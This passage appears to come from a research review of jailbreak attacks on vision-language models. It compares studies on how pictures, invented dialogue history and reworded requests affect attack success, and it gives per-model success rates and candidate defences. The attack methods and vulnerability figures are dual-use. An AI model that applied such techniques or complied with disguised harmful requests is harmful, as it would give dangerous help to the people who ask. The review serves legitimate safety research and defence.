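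## Studies that separate the image, the dialogue and the wording

VisCo combines a picture, an invented dialogue and a reworded request, and its ablation never removed only the picture. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 vary these parts separately. They show whether pictures and dialogue tend to matter, and on which models, but they all use other attacks, so they can't establish how much of VisCo's 85% success rate comes from the image.

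### Pictures compared with equivalent text

Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, tested four attacks that disguise the harmful part of a HarmBench request. Each attack has one version that disguises it with pictures and another that uses only text. Three language models scored each answer, and only clear, usable help counted as a success. The table gives the percentage of requests on which at least one of several attempts succeeded, with the picture version first. The two replacement attacks share one text version.

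| Attack (picture / text) | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher | 8.2 / 5.7 | 40.9 / 10.7 | 97.5 / 89.3 | 14.5 / 15.1 |
| Replaced object | 11.5 / 16.9 | 4.1 / 8.1 | 52.0 / 58.8 | 45.6 / 19.0 |
| Replaced lettering | 14.4 / 16.9 | 12.9 / 8.1 | 32.8 / 58.8 | 48.6 / 19.0 |
| Riddle | 13.2 / 24.5 | 13.8 / 39.6 | 52.2 / 67.9 | 6.3 / not reported |

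The cipher result on Claude Haiku 4.5 is the paper's main example of a gap between text and image safety. That gap is large, but it isn't general. Across all 23 pairs of results, which also cover two open Qwen models, the picture version of the attack worked better in 11 and the text version in 12. The text version worked better in every riddle comparison, which Azulay and colleagues attribute to the picture riddles being more ambiguous. Some picture attacks may therefore have failed because the model misunderstood the image, not because it was safe, and could work better on models with better vision.

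VisCo instead uses its images to set up a scene that the dialogue refers to. The study is therefore more relevant to the general idea that images bypass safety training than to VisCo's particular method.

In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025), 26 human red teamers (testers who attack a system to find its weaknesses) wrote 363 prompts with images and 363 text-only equivalents, and 17 annotators rated the answers of four models, including GPT-4o. Text-only prompts succeeded slightly more often overall, but prompts with images succeeded more often against Qwen VL Plus. However, 211 of the 363 image prompts paired a harmless image with harmful text, so the image often contributed little to the attack.

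Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, sent the same prompts to newer models. GPT-5 produced harmful content for 27.4% of the prompts with pictures and 26.2% of those without. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 19% with pictures and 20% without. They also argue that GPT and Claude models became less safe between the two rounds, but their account of the first round is inconsistent. They describe text as more effective on every model, but list higher rates with pictures for three of the four.

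The closest comparison to VisCo comes from the same laboratory. *The Plot Twist* (Guo, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested an attack that builds a story around the request, told in text, in pictures or in both. The target was Janus-Pro, an open model that can read and generate images. On AdvBench, a collection of 520 harmful requests, the attack succeeded 74.6% of the time with text alone, 72.1% with pictures alone and 85.0% with both. On 400 HarmBench requests, the figures were 75.8%, 74.0% and 75.3%. Adding pictures to the text therefore raised the success rate by 10 points on AdvBench but did not raise it on HarmBench. Guo and colleagues conclude that the visual part is "not uniformly necessary", although the group's earlier papers stressed the importance of the image. This conclusion rests on tests of one model.

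### Wording and visual context varied separately

Azulay and colleagues, like many designers of image attacks, reword the request when they move part of it into a picture. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* that this makes it unclear whether the picture or the new wording made the attack succeed.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MMJailBench*, avoid the problem by combining every option with every other: 272 harmful aims, 6 ways of framing the request, 5 kinds of relevant picture, and 2 ways of delivering the instruction (typed or written inside an image). That gives

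272 × 6 × 5 × 2 = 16,320 inputs,

which the team sent to each of 16 models. GPT-5 judged the answers on a five-point scale, with 4 and 5 counting as successes.

A separate comparison tested whether the picture had to be relevant to the request. Without a picture, 34.8% of attacks succeeded. A blank image, visual noise or a nature photo raised that to between 35.5% and 37.0%, while the five kinds of relevant picture raised it to between 43.2% and 47.7%. Relevant pictures therefore added about 10 points on average, nearly all of it because of their content. This is the best evidence that a VisCo-style scene could help an attack succeed, although the inputs contained no invented dialogue.

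Putting the instruction inside an image made attacks less successful. Typed instructions succeeded 50.7% of the time, compared with 40.6% for instructions in images. Most of that gap remained after the team excluded inputs that the model had misread.

Framing had a larger effect than pictures, with more than 40 points between the most and least successful of the six framings. The size of each range depends on which options the researchers included, and a single very weak framing can make the range wide, so the results don't show that wording matters four times as much as the image. They do fit the rough estimate from VisCo's ablation, in which the reworded request seemed to contribute more than the dialogue.

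Wording matters even in an attack designed around images. *Contextual Image Attack* reports an ablation on SafeBench-Tiny in which the full attack succeeded on 60% of requests with GPT-4o. Success fell to 36% when the picture contained the original harmful request instead of a softened version. Removing the picture also reduced success substantially, so both the wording and the picture seem to contribute.

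Results from older models may exaggerate the effect of an image by itself. Wei and colleagues report that adding a blank image to an openly harmful request raised the success rate on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small model from 2023, by 28%. In *MMJailBench*, a blank image added only 2 points.

### Whether VisCo's requests need their pictures

In *Visual Exclusivity Attacks*, Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2026) propose a strict test of whether harm depends on an image. An input passes if it meets three conditions:

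- A text-only model cannot achieve the harmful goal from the written request, however someone paraphrases it.
- A model that sees the picture can achieve it.
- A text-only model still cannot achieve it when given a description of the picture up to 512 tokens (words or word fragments) long.

A request to explain how the parts in a technical diagram fit together might pass, because a short description would leave out spatial detail the answer needs.

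Most of VisCo's requests probably don't need images to convey their harmful goal. The questions in MM-SafetyBench state that goal in words, and Zhang and colleagues class the benchmark's pictures as wrappers for a request that is already complete. VisCo's own relevance check also suggests that the images aren't needed. It replaces the pictures in the conversation with captions, has a language model without safety training answer the final request, and compares that answer with the attacker's original aim. The check would make little sense if the captions left out something essential.

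The check doesn't prove that the pictures are unnecessary. It stops after three rounds even if the answer is still off target, and an answer can be relevant without being fully harmful. Miao and colleagues don't report how often the captioned version passed the check.

HarmBench's picture-based items are better candidates. Zhang and colleagues class them as depending on the picture, but note that HarmBench does not enforce the condition about descriptions.

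A request that fails this test, because words could supply the same information as the image, may still be less likely to be refused when it comes with a picture. Sending VisCo's conversations to the target models with captions in place of the pictures would show whether this is so, and the attack already creates the captioned version for its relevance check.

### What conversation history adds

The clearest controlled evidence on dialogue comes from a text-only study. In *Automating Deception*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2025) wrote 1,500 five-message conversations that start innocently and end with a harmful request. They sent each conversation to seven models message by message, then sent the final message without the earlier ones. The final message was worded the same both times, so any difference in the responses comes from the conversation history.

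| Model | Illegal activity: alone | With history | Offensive content: alone | With history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.7% | 33.5% | 88.0% | 97.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.4% | 59.4% | 73.8% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5 | 28.9% | 43.9% | 78.8% | 84.6% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 11.6% | 24.1% | 78.8% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 11.8% | 14.4% | 71.2% | 80.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

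With 1,000 illegal-activity requests per model, the increases of 32 to 33 points on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini are far too large to be chance. They make it plausible that dialogue also helps VisCo against GPT-4o, though VisCo's own ablation was too small to show whether it does. But conversation history reduced success on offensive content for GPT-4o and GPT-5 Mini, so a longer conversation doesn't always help.

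Unlike in VisCo, the models in this study wrote their own earlier replies. Invented replies can contain material the model would never have written, which might make them more persuasive or easier to identify as invented.

The near-zero rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash also apply only to these conversations, which follow two scripts. Guo and colleagues' story attack got unsafe answers from the same model on 88.3% of AdvBench requests, and on 42.0% when the answer also had to be relevant to count.

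A control experiment in *When Think-with-Image Meets Safety* by Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) suggests that conversation history has little effect unless it relates to the request. They put an ordinary completed text exchange before 202 MM-SafetyBench questions and tested seven models. Success rates stayed within 5 percentage points of those for the questions alone; some rose and others fell. If the same holds for VisCo, the content of its dialogue matters much more than the mere presence of earlier turns.

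### What happens inside the models

*Contextual Image Attack* suggests why images might defeat safety training. The team created 50 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts and recorded the internal activity of InternVL2.5-78B, one of VisCo's targets, as it processed them. With text prompts, a linear classifier (one that draws a flat boundary between two groups) separated harmful from harmless prompts with 91% accuracy in the model's final layer. With the team's contextual images, the two groups overlapped almost completely.

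The team also measured the separation layer by layer with the Fisher ratio. For a single feature, this compares the distance between the two groups' averages with the spread inside each group:

F = (μ₁ − μ₂)² / (σ₁² + σ₂²).

It rose steadily through the layers for text and stayed near zero for the images.

The comparison changes both the medium and the wording, so it is not strong evidence that pictures alone hide harm from the model. The text prompts were plain, while the images contained softened versions of them inside a scene. The attack also sends the same typed message with every picture, which makes harmful and harmless inputs more alike. A fair control would give the model the softened wording as text. Without it, the lost separation could come from the picture, the rewording or both. The team also did not measure VisCo's inputs.

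Wei and colleagues left the harmful wording in the text and found something quite different. In three open models of 7 to 19 billion parameters, requests formed three distinct groups: harmless, harmful but refused, and harmful but answered. The harmful answers often included safety warnings. They conclude that these models detect the harm but fail to act on it. The two findings are compatible if models detect explicit harmful wording but miss disguised wording, which would again make the wording important. However, the models in the two studies also differ greatly in size and age.

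### Defences

Wei and colleagues turned their finding into a defence. They calculate a direction *d* pointing from the average internal state for refused requests to the average for requests the model answered. They then measure how far adding the picture moves the model along it:

s = (h_with picture − h_text only) · d.

If *s* is more than a fifth of the total movement, the defence subtracts *s* × *d* from the model's internal state, which removes the harmful part of the shift and leaves the rest. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, this cut the success rate of MM-SafetyBench attacks that combine pictures with lettering from 81.4% to 11.7%, with almost no loss of performance on ordinary tasks.

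The method would not necessarily stop VisCo. It corrects only for what the picture adds, and the team acknowledges that it offers no protection against text-only attacks. If VisCo succeeds mainly because of its dialogue and wording, there may be little to subtract. The method also requires access to the model's internals, so only the company running a closed model could apply it to that model.

Image tools offer a less direct form of protection. Tian and colleagues had models solve a harmless visual puzzle with an external image tool before they received the harmful question. This lowered the attack success rate by around 30% on average, in relative terms. On Qwen3-VL-235B, for example, it fell from 36.1% to 23.8%, and it was 25.7% when the researchers replaced the tool's output with a blank or noisy image. Using the tool therefore seems to matter more than what it returns. But the protection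 is partial, and a provider would have to insert the tool step itself, since VisCo's attacker writes the conversation history.

Checking the model's final answer may be more practical, because VisCo counts as successful only if that answer is openly harmful. Azulay and colleagues found that a small filter model caught most of the harmful answers to their picture cipher and rarely flagged refusals.

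Kumarappan and Mujoo suggest checking the input by judging the last request again without the preceding conversation. This suits their attack because its final message is openly suspicious. VisCo's reworded final request is harder to catch this way, since it sometimes works even without the dialogue.

Russinovich and Salem proposed having providers keep the conversation record. For the same reason, this would stop VisCo's invented replies but not an attacker who sends only the reworded request.

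None of these studies includes VisCo in its main defence experiments, and Miao and colleagues didn't test any defences either. Any estimate of how well these measures would work against VisCo is therefore an inference.

### VisCo's targets and newer models

Anyone with a copy of the three open models that VisCo targeted can keep running them. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash are usable only while OpenAI and Google host them, and both companies have since released several newer generations.

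The older image attacks that VisCo outperformed have become weak against some newer models. In Azulay and colleagues' tests on GPT-5.2, FigStep succeeded on 3.8% of requests, and MM-SafetyBench's combination of picture and lettering succeeded on 6.1%. But FigStep succeeded on 45.9% of requests with Claude Haiku 4.5.

Results for a single newer model also vary widely with the attack. GPT-5 complied with 2.2% of the inputs in *MMJailBench*, the lowest rate of the 16 models. Zhang and colleagues trained an attacker to plan whole conversations around technical images. Its success rate was 13.8% on GPT-5 and 46.3% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, while none of the existing attacks they tried exceeded 3.1% on GPT-5. GPT-5 complied with 43.9% of illegal-activity requests in Kumarappan and Mujoo's text conversations. The studies also differ in their requests and scoring, but results this far apart make it unsafe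 to infer VisCo's success on GPT-5 from any of them.
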